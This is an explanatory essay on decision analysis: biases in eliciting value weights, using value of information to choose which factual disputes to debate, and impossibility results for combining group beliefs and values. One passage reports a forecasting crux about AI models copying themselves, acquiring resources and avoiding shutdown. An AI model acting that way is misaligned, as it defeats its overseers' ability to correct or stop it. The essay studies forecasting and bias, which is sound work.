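A value weight is a person's answer to a question, and people often answer differently when the question covers a different range of outcomes or divides the same concerns in another way. Gus may therefore be able to raise the judge's weight on injuries by changing the question, without telling stories about injured children.

### Three ways to ask for a weight

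To weigh injuries against mobility, the judge needs to know how many injuries are at stake. Suppose traffic now injures 100 people a year in the city, and engineers expect 60 injuries a year if the taxis are safer than human drivers and 160 if they are not. On a scale from 0 at 160 injuries to 1 at 60, the present level scores 0.6, as it did earlier.

The quickest method is direct rating. The analyst names the attributes, asks Dora to rate each one's importance from 0 to 100, and divides each rating by the total. If she gives injuries 100 and mobility 25, her weights are 0.8 and 0.2. People answer such questions readily, but Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, calls them meaningless. Whether saving lives matters more than saving money depends on how many lives and how much money. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of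 economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family buying a car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should have little influence on which one the family buys, even though it sounds as if it deserves a large weight.

Swing weighting includes each attribute's range in the question. Morton's house buyer imagines a house that is the worst on every attribute. It costs £220,000, is far from the centre, has no character and measures 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers wishes that would each raise one attribute to its best level, and the buyer ranks them. She then rates each improvement as a fraction of the one she wanted most. Dora would start from a city with 160 injuries a year and no new transport for people who can't drive. If she would first reduce injuries to 60, and thinks the mobility gain is worth a quarter as much, her weights are again 0.8 and 0.2.

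A trade-off question asks for a choice instead of a fraction. Dora compares a city that has 60 injuries a year and no new transport with one that has the new transport and 160 injuries. She prefers the first, so the analyst raises its injuries until she has no preference between the two. If she reaches that point at 135 injuries, the new transport is worth as much to her as preventing 25 injuries a year. That is a quarter of the 100-injury range, so the weights are the same as before, provided that each injury matters equally to her.

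In practice, the methods often produce different weights. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, compared five of them in an internet experiment. In one method, people give 10 points to the least important attribute and work upwards, and they might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. In another, they give 100 to the most important attribute and work downwards, and the same people might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is the same, but the top attribute's weight is 50% by the first method and 29% by the second. Pöyhönen concludes that the numbers mainly express a ranking, although the theory treats them as measurements of how much each attribute matters.

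### When the range changes

Suppose better data narrow the engineers' forecasts to 80 injuries a year if the taxis are safer and 130 if they are not. The range is now half as wide, so going from its worst to its best level should be worth half as much to Dora. She still values the new transport as much as preventing 25 injuries a year. Her weights of 0.8 on injuries and 0.2 on mobility should therefore become 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.67 and 0.33 after rescaling to sum to 1. The present injury level still scores 0.6, and her threshold for permitting the taxis falls from 35% to 10%. If she keeps saying that injuries matter four times as much as mobility, she will keep the old threshold and may vote against taxis that her own values favour.

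People tend to make this mistake. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*) varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights less than the theory requires. Their index of range sensitivity is 0 for someone who doesn't change her weights and 1 for someone who adjusts them fully. The average was 0.34, according to Monat (2009, *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*). If Dora made only a third of the necessary change, her weight on injuries would fall to about 0.76 and her threshold would be 28%.

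The form of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested all three methods. By Monat's account, direct ratings scored 0.12 on the index, swing weights 0.62, and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer attributes this to people noticing the range more when they have to compare an amount of one attribute with an amount of another. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found swing and trade-off weights more sensitive than direct ones.

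Even a score of 0.62 can leave the wrong option ranked first. Monat imagines a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on her list cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. When the analyst rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 10, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7 points. The Accord gets 3, although it costs $200 more and is better on the other three attributes. Adjusting fully for the narrow range of prices would reduce the weight on price to 0.18, and the Accord would win easily. With the partial adjustment that Fischer measured for swing weighting, price keeps a weight of 0.51 and the Cavalier still wins, by 5.1 points to 4.9. Monat designed the example to produce the wrong choice, and accepts that weak adjustment often doesn't change the result.

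Something similar may happen in real decisions. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) mentions a participant in a decision about wind farms who weighted a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times as heavily as a €117 million difference in investment costs. That weighting seems to reflect a general feeling that public acceptance is important, though it may have been a considered view.

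A debater can exploit range effects without saying anything false. Gus can accept the narrower forecasts, then ask the judge whether injuries still matter four times as much to her as mobility. If she says yes, she keeps her threshold at 35% when it should have fallen to 10%.

Faye can widen the range instead. Suppose that, before the forecasts narrow, she mentions a third proposal that nobody supports, to license experimental taxis that might injure 260 people a year. If the injury scale now runs from 260 to 60, the present level scores 0.8, and the worst result of the original proposal scores 0.5 instead of 0. Dora should then raise her weight on injuries to 0.89. If she leaves it at 0.8, an option she would never choose lowers her threshold for the original taxis from 35% to 10%. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns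 more generally that the ranking of options depends on the scoring scales if the weights stay the same.

### When one benefit becomes three

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives described using three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the effect was somewhat smaller with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

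Suppose Faye replaces "mobility" with three benefits for people who can't drive: getting to hospital, getting to work and visiting friends. Dora had rated injuries at 100 and mobility at 25, so her ratings for the three benefits should add up to 25, an average of about 8 each. But Dora may think 8 points is too few for getting someone to hospital. If she rates the three benefits at 20, 18 and 16, mobility's share of the total rises from 0.20 to 0.35, and the probability at which permitting the taxis becomes the better choice falls from 0.35 to 0.06. Faye has caused this shift without counting anything twice or listing anything false.

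Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction could prevent this bias. They compared university students with local residents on a real question, how to regulate the water in a Finnish lake and river system. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all residents showed it, and the total weight they gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it. A master's thesis on the experiment, *Structuring Effects in Environmental Decision Models*, reports that the effect was equally large for environmental and economic attributes.

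If Dora reacted as the residents did, the three benefits together would get three times the rating that mobility had, and their combined weight would be 0.43. She would then permit the taxis even if she were certain they were more dangerous than human drivers. Marttunen and colleagues also note that some of the students treated the task as a calculation exercise and aimed to minimise the bias, which makes their success less reassuring than it looks.

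However, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) pointed out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that the early evidence relied on averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights for all attributes. If four attributes each average about a quarter, three of them together average about three-quarters, and we can infer little from that about how any one person set their weights. Pöyhönen and colleagues later studied individuals and found that splitting an attribute did change their weights, but could lower them as well as raise them. Faye can expect a longer list to help her with most audiences, but she can't be sure it will work on Dora.

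The effect can also reverse if the judge first weighs broad headings and then divides each heading's weight among its objectives. Marttunen and colleagues studied 61 real decisions about energy and the environment, most of which used this procedure. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights that allowed a comparison, objectives under the heading with the fewest objectives had a higher average weight than those under the heading with the most. In about a third of the sets, the two headings had nearly equal total weights despite containing different numbers of objectives. If the judge worked this way, Faye would do better to give mobility its own heading and list injuries under "effects on the streets", beside noise, parking and congestion. The researchers couldn't establish how much of the pattern was bias, since the participants may really have cared more about the objectives under the headings with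 fewer objectives.

### Making the weights harder to move

One defence is to fix the ranges before the debate. Monat suggests that decision makers choose the best and worst levels from their own experience, so that the scale doesn't change with the options under discussion. That would stop Faye from stretching the scale by adding a proposal nobody wants. But ranges that feel natural may not lead to better weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than those based on other ranges.

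It may be safer to record the trade-off as well as the weight. Once Dora has said that the new transport is worth 25 injuries a year, an analyst can calculate the right weights for any range, so Dora doesn't have to adjust them in her head. This works as long as each injury matters equally to her, however many there are.

An analyst can detect splitting effects by asking for the weights twice, once with mobility as a single attribute and once with its three parts. If Dora's answers imply mobility weights of 0.20 and 0.35, the analyst shows her both and asks which is closer to what she means. She may not need to choose, because if she thinks the taxis have a 40% chance of being safer, she should permit them with either weight. The same test would work on an AI model that stands in for the judge, and would be much easier to repeat.

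*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) offers a way to correct the weights after they are elicited. Its model assumes that people start from equal weights and adjust too little towards what they really think. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign that participants in real decisions gave equal weights to the main objectives. The lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. The model could still be right, since it requires only that people adjust too little, but this finding is a reason to test the correction before relying on it.

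Marttunen and colleagues prefer to prevent the problem by simplifying any list of more than 15 objectives and putting a similar number of objectives under each heading. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* recommends weighting the items at the bottom of the hierarchy first. The most valued item under each heading then represents that heading in the next round, so participants compare specific improvements instead of labels such as "environment".

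Consistency checks elicit the same weight in another way. If Dora's weight on injuries is 0.8, she should be indifferent between a guarantee of safe streets without new transport and a gamble with an 80% chance of both benefits and a 20% chance of neither. Morton warns that many people find questions about gambles confusing, so a mismatch might only mean that Dora misunderstood the question. The evidence that checks and training remove bias is thin. Pöyhönen found that learning about the method reduced bias, but the groups were small and the thesis describes the result as very preliminary. It adds that published applications reported no such biases simply because nobody had checked for them.

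The most direct way to stop debaters from shifting the weights is to set them before the debaters speak. Dora would then answer without having heard Faye's list or Gus's stories. Setting the weights early also makes it harder for decision makers to discard them once they see the ranking, as US officials did with nuclear waste sites in 1986. But nobody knows the ranges at that point, which is why the British guidance has participants set weights only after scoring the options. A recorded trade-off would help with this too, because the analyst could apply it to whatever range the debate produced.

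Recent experiments give some idea of how much an AI debater could influence a judge who hears it first. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Kobi Hackenburg describes a contest between AI systems and expert human persuaders competing for £1,000 bonuses. The AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate money to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues found that its advantage came from supplying more factual information, faster than any human could. When they held it to human speed and message length, the advantage disappeared. Limiting the length and pace of a debate might therefore help, though the judge would still face an AI as persuasive as a champion debater.

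These experiments measured persuasion and donations but did not isolate value weights. Someone who gives more to charity after talking to an AI may have learned that her money would do more good than she thought, or she may have come to care more about the people it helps. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask for her probabilities and her trade-offs separately, before and after the conversation.

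### Measuring a weight or building one

Locking in Dora's weights early makes most sense if she already has some. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found reasons to doubt that people always do. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Slovic argued in a 1995 article, "The Construction of Preference", that people often work out their preferences while answering, and that the form of the question affects the preferences they form. If this is true of Dora, she may have had no weight on mobility until someone asked. The short list and the long list would then have led her to form different weights, and it would be a mistake to ask which list measured her values correctly.

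Other evidence suggests that weights are more stable. Monat recounts six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron. In five of them, the range had no effect on people's weights. Beattie and Baron took this as support for a "true weight" that people carry from one context to another. But a stable weight isn't necessarily a considered trade-off. Someone who says "safety comes first" regardless of the range may be repeating a general attitude, and a council can't use that attitude to work out how many injuries the new transport is worth. Marttunen and colleagues add that when two methods give different weights, researchers can't know which set reflects a participant's true opinion.

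If elicitation measures weights that already exist, the analyst should do it early and be suspicious of later changes. If Gus's stories take Dora from 0.8 to 0.9, they have probably distorted her answer. But if elicitation helps to build the weights, her first answer has no special authority. The analyst's wording shaped it, and she may have given the matter less thought then than she did during the debate. The stories may also have helped her understand what a serious injury does to a family. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded in 1993 that analysts should work more like architects than archaeologists, and help people build values they can defend. An AI debater could help with that, but it would do so with a particular verdict in mind.

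Neither view justifies letting the weights change unnoticed. The analyst can record Dora's trade-off before the debate, let her revise it afterwards if she gives a reason, and calculate the result with both the original and the revised trade-off. If the two results differ, the council will know that her verdict depended on a change in her values, and can ask her what changed them.

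## Choosing which factual disputes are worth debating

Once Dora has stated her probabilities and trade-offs, an analyst can work out which disputed facts could change her choice. It makes sense to do this before the debate, because people argue about many facts that don't affect what they should do, and a judge has limited time.

### Varying one input at a time

The usual check is one-way sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst moves one input through its plausible range, keeps the others at their best estimates, and sees whether the ranking of the options changes. Threshold analysis finds the exact value of the input at which the ranking changes. With Dora's earlier figures (p = 0.4 and w = 0.8), permitting the taxis is worth 0.52 to her and waiting is worth 0.48.

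| Input | Dora's figure | Plausible range | Permitting's lead over waiting | Her choice changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the taxis are safer | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | −0.12 to 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Weight on injuries | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.16 to −0.08 | 0.83 |
| Score for the present injury level | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.12 to −0.04 | 0.65 |

Analysts often draw such results as a tornado diagram, which has a horizontal bar for each input, with the longest at the top. All three inputs could change Dora's choice, but a debate about facts can help only with the first, because the other two are value judgments. Since her weight of 0.8 is close to the threshold of 0.83, she should probably think harder about that weight before anyone argues about accident records.

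A nearby threshold can matter less than it seems to, because choosing the wrong option near it loses little expected utility. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, objected that the established measures accounted only for how likely a decision was to change, not for how much was at stake when it did. They recommended using the value of information instead.

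### What a perfect answer would be worth

The value of information is the expected gain in utility from learning something before choosing. If the decision maker could learn the true state of the world, s, for certain, its value would be

EVPI = Σ p(s)·maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σ p(s)·u(a, s)

EVPI is the expected value of perfect information, and maxₐ means taking the best option. In the first term the decision maker chooses after learning the state, and in the second she chooses before learning it.

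If Dora learned that the taxis were safer, she would permit them and get a utility of 1. If she learned they were not, she would wait and get 0.48, instead of the 0.20 she would get by permitting them. Her expected utility with perfect information is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.688. Without it she gets 0.52, so the gain is 0.168. Dora gives a weight of 0.8 to a range of 100 injuries a year, which makes each injury worth 0.008. Knowing whether the taxis are safer is therefore worth as much to her as preventing 21 injuries a year.

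The same figure equals the chance that the answer changes her choice (0.6) multiplied by what she gains when it does (0.28). Older sensitivity measures would include only the 0.6.

### A debate that is sometimes wrong

No debate gives perfect information. If v is the verdict, the value of hearing it is

Σ P(v)·maxₐ E[u(a) | v] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

where E[u(a) | v] is the expected utility of option a after that verdict. Suppose a debate leads the judge to the truth 80% of the time, whether or not the taxis are safer. A verdict that they are safer raises Dora's probability from 40% to 73%, and she permits them as she would have done anyway. A verdict that they are not safer lowers it to 14%, and she waits.

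The debate helps her when it correctly warns her off dangerous taxis, which gains her 0.28. It hurts her when it warns her off safe ones, which costs her 0.52. Her expected gain is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.093

or about 12 injuries a year. If the debate is right only 60% of the time, the gain falls to 0.018, or about two injuries a year. Below about 55% she gains nothing. Even a verdict against the taxis would then leave her probability above 35%, so she would permit them whatever the verdict was.

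This assumes that Dora knows how accurate the debate is and discounts the verdict accordingly. If she always followed the verdict of a debate that was right half of the time, her expected utility would be 0.50, which is less than she would get by skipping the debate. The debate's value depends on how often she is right after listening. Even if two debaters know everything about driverless taxis, their debate is worth only about a tenth as much as a perfect answer if she is right only 60% of the time after hearing it.

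The value of perfect information is still a useful upper limit on what to spend on a test. In an MIT lecture on testing before a decision, Richard de Neufville advises rejecting any test that costs more than this. From experience, he would also reject any test that costs more than half this value, though he admits he can't document that rule. For Dora, a debate with 80% accuracy is worth 55% of a perfect answer, so the rule would be about right. If the debate were only 60% accurate, the rule would let her spend far more than it was worth.

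### Different judges need different debates

The value of a debate also depends on the judge's value weights. Here are the results for four judges who all put p at 0.4.

| Weight on injuries | Choice without a debate | Gain from a perfect answer | Gain at 80% accuracy | Accuracy needed for any gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Permit | 0 | 0 | None is enough |
| 0.7 | Permit | 0.072 | 0.011 | 76% |
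| 0.8 | Permit | 0.168 | 0.093 | 55% |
| 0.9 | Wait | 0.184 | 0.094 | 59% |

(Each judge has her own utility scale, so a larger number in one row doesn't mean that she would benefit more than the judge in another.)

The judge with a weight of 0.6 would permit the taxis whether or not they were safer, so she has no use for a debate about their safety. But she might need one about whether people who can't drive would use them. Suppose everyone gives a 10% chance, whether or not the taxis are safe, that these people won't, in which case permitting the taxis does nothing for mobility. A perfect answer about use is then worth 0.012 to her, and one about safety is still worth nothing. To the judge with a weight of 0.9, a perfect answer about safety is worth 0.18, and one about use is worth nothing, because she would wait even if everyone who can't drive used the taxis.

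An organiser can't choose a neutral topic by picking "the most important factual question", because a debate on safety serves people who care a great deal about injuries, while a debate on passengers serves people who care more about mobility. If the judge is a panel, or a model trained to stand in for the public, the organiser should calculate each topic's value under several sets of weights and publish the results. The organiser shouldn't leave the choice to the debaters alone, because Faye, who wants the taxis permitted, has no reason to suggest a question whose answer could lead Dora to wait.

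### Disputes that matter only together

Checking one dispute at a time can miss those that matter in combination. Suppose the taxis will be safer than human drivers if the software can cope with snow, remote operators can take over in time, or both. Each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of working, so p is 0.75 and Dora would permit the taxis.

If she learned that the software couldn't cope with snow, p would fall to 0.5, which is still above her threshold of 0.35. Bad news about the operators would have the same effect. In a one-way analysis, neither dispute would therefore seem worth debating, and settling either one alone does have zero value. But there is a 25% chance that both safeguards fail, in which case she should wait. Settling both disputes is worth 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.07 to her, or about nine injuries a year. The second debate is needed only if the first shows that one safeguard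 fails.

*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) compared the two approaches on a real medical decision. In 1987, Plante and colleagues analysed treatments for a throat cancer and found that surgery followed by radiation was best, with 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. Their sensitivity analysis identified five inputs as important. Felli and Hazen gave each input a probability distribution, based on the ranges and comments in the original study, and used simulation to estimate how much it would be worth to know the true values.

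Perfect information about any one of the five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable single input to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which wasn't among the five. Plante and colleagues hadn't varied that input, so its omission wasn't entirely due to the method. Knowing both this chance and the quality of life after radiation was worth 3.3%, more than knowing any single input. Felli and Hazen say this fits their general finding that conventional analyses overstate how sensitive decisions are. An organiser who relied on such an analysis would tend to hold too many debates and might still leave out the most useful one.

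Ronald Howard published the theory of information value in 1966, but few fields routinely calculate it. Engineers and environmental scientists have paid little attention to such measures, although planners in British Columbia used one to assess an experiment with river flows. The method has become more common in health economics, partly because of faster ways of computing it, according to *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2017).

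### Ranking cruxes by how far they would move a forecast

The taxi calculations require a list of the disputed facts. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, developed ways to find and rank such facts. Its test case was whether AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, by 2100.

The institute uses "crux" in a looser sense, for an event that would change someone's forecast, whether or not any decision depended on it. Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux c. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define the value of information as

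P(c)·D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c)·D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(r, s) = r·ln(r/s) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)) measures how far a forecast has moved from s to r. The result is an average of the two possible changes in the forecast, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is. Dividing it by the value of knowing for certain whether U will happen gives a percentage of the maximum.

For example, a forecaster gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux a 35% chance. She would raise her estimate for the catastrophe to 28% if the crux happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. This crux scores about 2%. On the same measure, a debate on the taxis with 60% accuracy would score about 3% for Dora. A perfectly accurate debate would score 100% for every judge, including the one with a weight of 0.6, who would permit the taxis whatever the result. An analyst can therefore use the institute's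 measure to find which answers would change people's beliefs, but needs the options and the value weights to find which would change a decision.

To find candidate cruxes, McCaslin and colleagues held interviews of about an hour with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The interviewees named events that would greatly change their forecast and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by a series of dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. They could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became one of the most valuable questions.

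The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters rated each in about a minute, and five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators stood in for the experts. Thirteen questions went on to a longer survey, in which superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each. Among the questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The best question for 2030, about AI systems shutting many people out of things like bank accounts or elections, scored 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

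With only eight people rating the questions, one very high rating could raise an average substantially. The quick screening also worked badly for the experts. As a check, the researchers had included a question chosen at random from those that both groups of screeners had ranked in the bottom half. The experts ranked this question, about AI systems making purchases on their own, second among the questions for 2030. A quick first pass may discard some of the best cruxes, especially if it relies on other people's guesses about what would change the judge's mind.

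### Cruxes for people who disagree

In a second project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied which cruxes would bring two camps closer together. The camps were 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

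The median forecast of a catastrophe fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end among the worried, and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Several people said that outside events, not the discussions, had changed their minds. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four for forecasts of about an hour. They ranked the cruxes using a second measure, the value of discrimination, which estimates how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people.

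The best crux for narrowing the gap between sceptical and worried participants was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. Even so, it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair, whose forecasts started 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which METR doesn't find them and the gap shrinks to about 19 points because the worried participant lowers their forecast a little.

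Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median worried participant would change their forecast on learning whether the US economy had grown by 4% a year, or whether the government had required tests of AI systems before release. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Rosenberg and colleagues note that both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power, but two questions meant to capture this still scored zero.

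The two camps also had different cruxes. The sceptics' best question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. The worried participants' best question was whether well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates. The only similarity between the two sides' top five questions was that each side trusted its own experts. The question about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the gap between the camps, because both sides thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, and in that case the worried participants would become more worried and the typical sceptic wouldn't move.

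"Will people I trust change their minds?" may be the most informative question available, but debaters can do little with it. It stands in for whatever evidence would persuade those people, and a judge needs to hear that evidence. More generally, the institute looked for events that would settle something by 2030, while a debate needs a claim that arguments and existing evidence can settle now. The small change in views after eight weeks of discussion suggests that a good crux for the institute's purpose can be a poor debate topic.

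*Roots of Disagreement* also didn't ask what people would believe if several cruxes turned out the same way, so it could have missed combinations like the two safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues tested combinations, but only of their top four questions and only with the superforecasters. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and each additional question doubles that number.

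Asking everyone to rate the same list raises a deeper difficulty, because people who disagree often divide up the problem in different ways, as the LessWrong essay *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* observes. Faye might think about taxi safety in terms of software errors and Gus in terms of how pedestrians behave, and a list based on either person's approach would leave out much of the other's reasoning. An analyst can reduce this difficulty by having each side write its own candidates before anyone ranks them.

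### Cheaper questions, and what is still missing

In August 2024 the institute opened its four most informative indicators to the public. The series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), pairs each indicator with the extinction question so people can say how one would affect the other. The institute also began a regular survey of AI specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the survey's forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if a debate brought them all to the same view.

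The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one later round of the survey, whose questions were designed around the disputed claim that AI will speed up AI research enough to cause an explosion in capabilities. This is closer to what a debate needs, because the claim is about a mechanism, which people can examine before its results arrive.

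McCaslin and colleagues considered labour the main limitation of their method and suggested using language models to reduce it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) have since built a system in which AI agents search the web, write forecasting questions and determine the answers. It produced 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later. Writing questions therefore now takes much less labour, but the system doesn't establish which questions would change anyone's mind.

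That requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if METR found dangerous abilities. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. After talking to people at the institute, he lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. If AI systems become good at them, an analyst could screen hundreds of candidate cruxes, singly and in pairs, before a debate begins. She would still need Dora's own probabilities and weights, because a crux that would change a well-informed forecaster's choice might not change Dora's.

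## Combining different people's probabilities and utilities

Dora has been the only judge so far, but a public decision affects many people. They want different things, and even those who have studied the question rarely agree on the probabilities.

The natural way to handle disagreements about probabilities and utilities is to average each separately, but this can lead a group to reject a policy that every member wants. An analyst averages the experts' probabilities, perhaps giving more weight to those with better records, and averages the public's utilities. She then puts both averages into the expected utility formula, as if they belonged to one person. Everyone's opinion counts, and each group answers only the questions it has standing to answer.

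### How averaging can overrule everyone

Suppose Ann and Bob have to decide on a policy whose effects depend on whether some state of the world, S, holds. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both of them.

| | Chance of S | Value of the policy in S | Value otherwise | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 1 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.1 | −5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Group, using the averages | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

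Ann calculates the policy's expected utility as 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so she favours it. Bob disagrees with her about both the facts and the values but gets the same expected utility, so he favours it too. The group's average utility for the policy is −2 whether or not S holds, so the group rejects it.

Giving people unequal weights hardly helps. Even if the group used Ann's probability alone, it would still reject the policy unless it also gave her values about 92% of the weight.

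The group could instead average the two expected utilities of 0.4, which would respect the agreement. But then it would have no probability of its own. It would bet on S if only Ann wanted the prize and against S if only Bob did, because only that person's expected utility would matter. Anyone who asked the group how likely S was would get no consistent answer to check against evidence.

### Three impossibility theorems

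Averaging people's beliefs and values separately breaks the ex ante Pareto principle. Under this principle, if everyone prefers one option, given their own beliefs and values, the group should prefer it too. "Ex ante" means people form these preferences before they know how things will turn out.

A cleverer formula than averaging would not solve the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered every procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs and its values only on individual values. They required the group to accept any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, under which one person's probabilities always become the group's, can meet these conditions. The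 rule has to set the group's probabilities without using anyone's values, so whatever compromise it produces, the members could have values that lead the group to choose one option when they all prefer another.

In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish considered two people who differ in both probabilities and utilities but share some preferences. If the group must maximise expected utility and respect every strict preference they share, it has to adopt one person's views entirely. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* extends this result to utilities that may depend on the state, and finds that the possible compromises are still very restricted.

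Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, covered groups of any size and applied Savage's axioms to both the members and the group. He considered two versions of the Pareto principle. The weak version applies only when everyone strictly prefers an option, and it leads to some form of dictatorship over either probabilities or utilities. The strong version also applies when some people prefer an option and the others are indifferent, and no rule can satisfy it. Both results require technical conditions that exclude cases such as one person's utilities being a mixture of other people's.

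An example shows why the strong version is impossible to satisfy. Suppose a city might build a playground that only Ann wants, and the council has to decide whether to build it if S holds or if S doesn't. Ann prefers building it if S holds, because she thinks S likely, and Bob doesn't mind. The group must therefore side with Ann, so if it maximises expected utility, it must think S more likely than not. Now suppose the city might instead build a bowling green that only Bob wants, and Bob thinks S unlikely. By the same reasoning, the group must think S less likely than not. No single probability meets both requirements. The group could satisfy the weak version by adopting all of Ann's views, since it would then never go against a preference that she and Bob share.

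The contradiction arises only when people disagree about both facts and values. If everyone accepts the same probabilities, averaging their utilities is safe, because the group's expected utility is then the average of the members' expected utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group with shared probabilities must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities to maximise expected utility and respect the preferences they all share. Averaging probabilities is also safe if everyone has the same values, or if only one person's values count, as when a single manager consults several experts.

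An ordinary decision analysis often avoids the problem by using the same expert probabilities for everyone. If experts told Ann and Bob that S had a 50% chance, and both believed it, each would expect −2 and reject the policy. But if Ann still thinks the chance is 90%, the analysis only shows what she would want if she trusted the experts, and she may still vote for the policy.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

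Most theorists who have discussed these results would give up the Pareto principle rather than the requirement that the group be rational. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) offers a reason for giving up the principle that doesn't depend on the theorems.

Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country considering a bridge to its rich, modern neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and ideas that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The rest value the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is ready to pay for it. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build, since a preference carries weight because of the reasons behind it, and here the reasons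 contradict each other. He calls such agreement spurious unanimity. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the organisation needs some other basis for deciding.

Ann and Bob's agreement looks even worse on inspection. If Ann is right about S, Bob should expect −4.4 from the policy. If Bob is right, Ann should expect −4.4. Each is therefore supporting something that, by their own beliefs, will probably do the other serious harm. Whatever happens, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 5. This is a good reason to reject the policy if a unit of Ann's utility matters as much as a unit of Bob's. (The averaging assumed that it does, which is a value judgment that neither of them made.)

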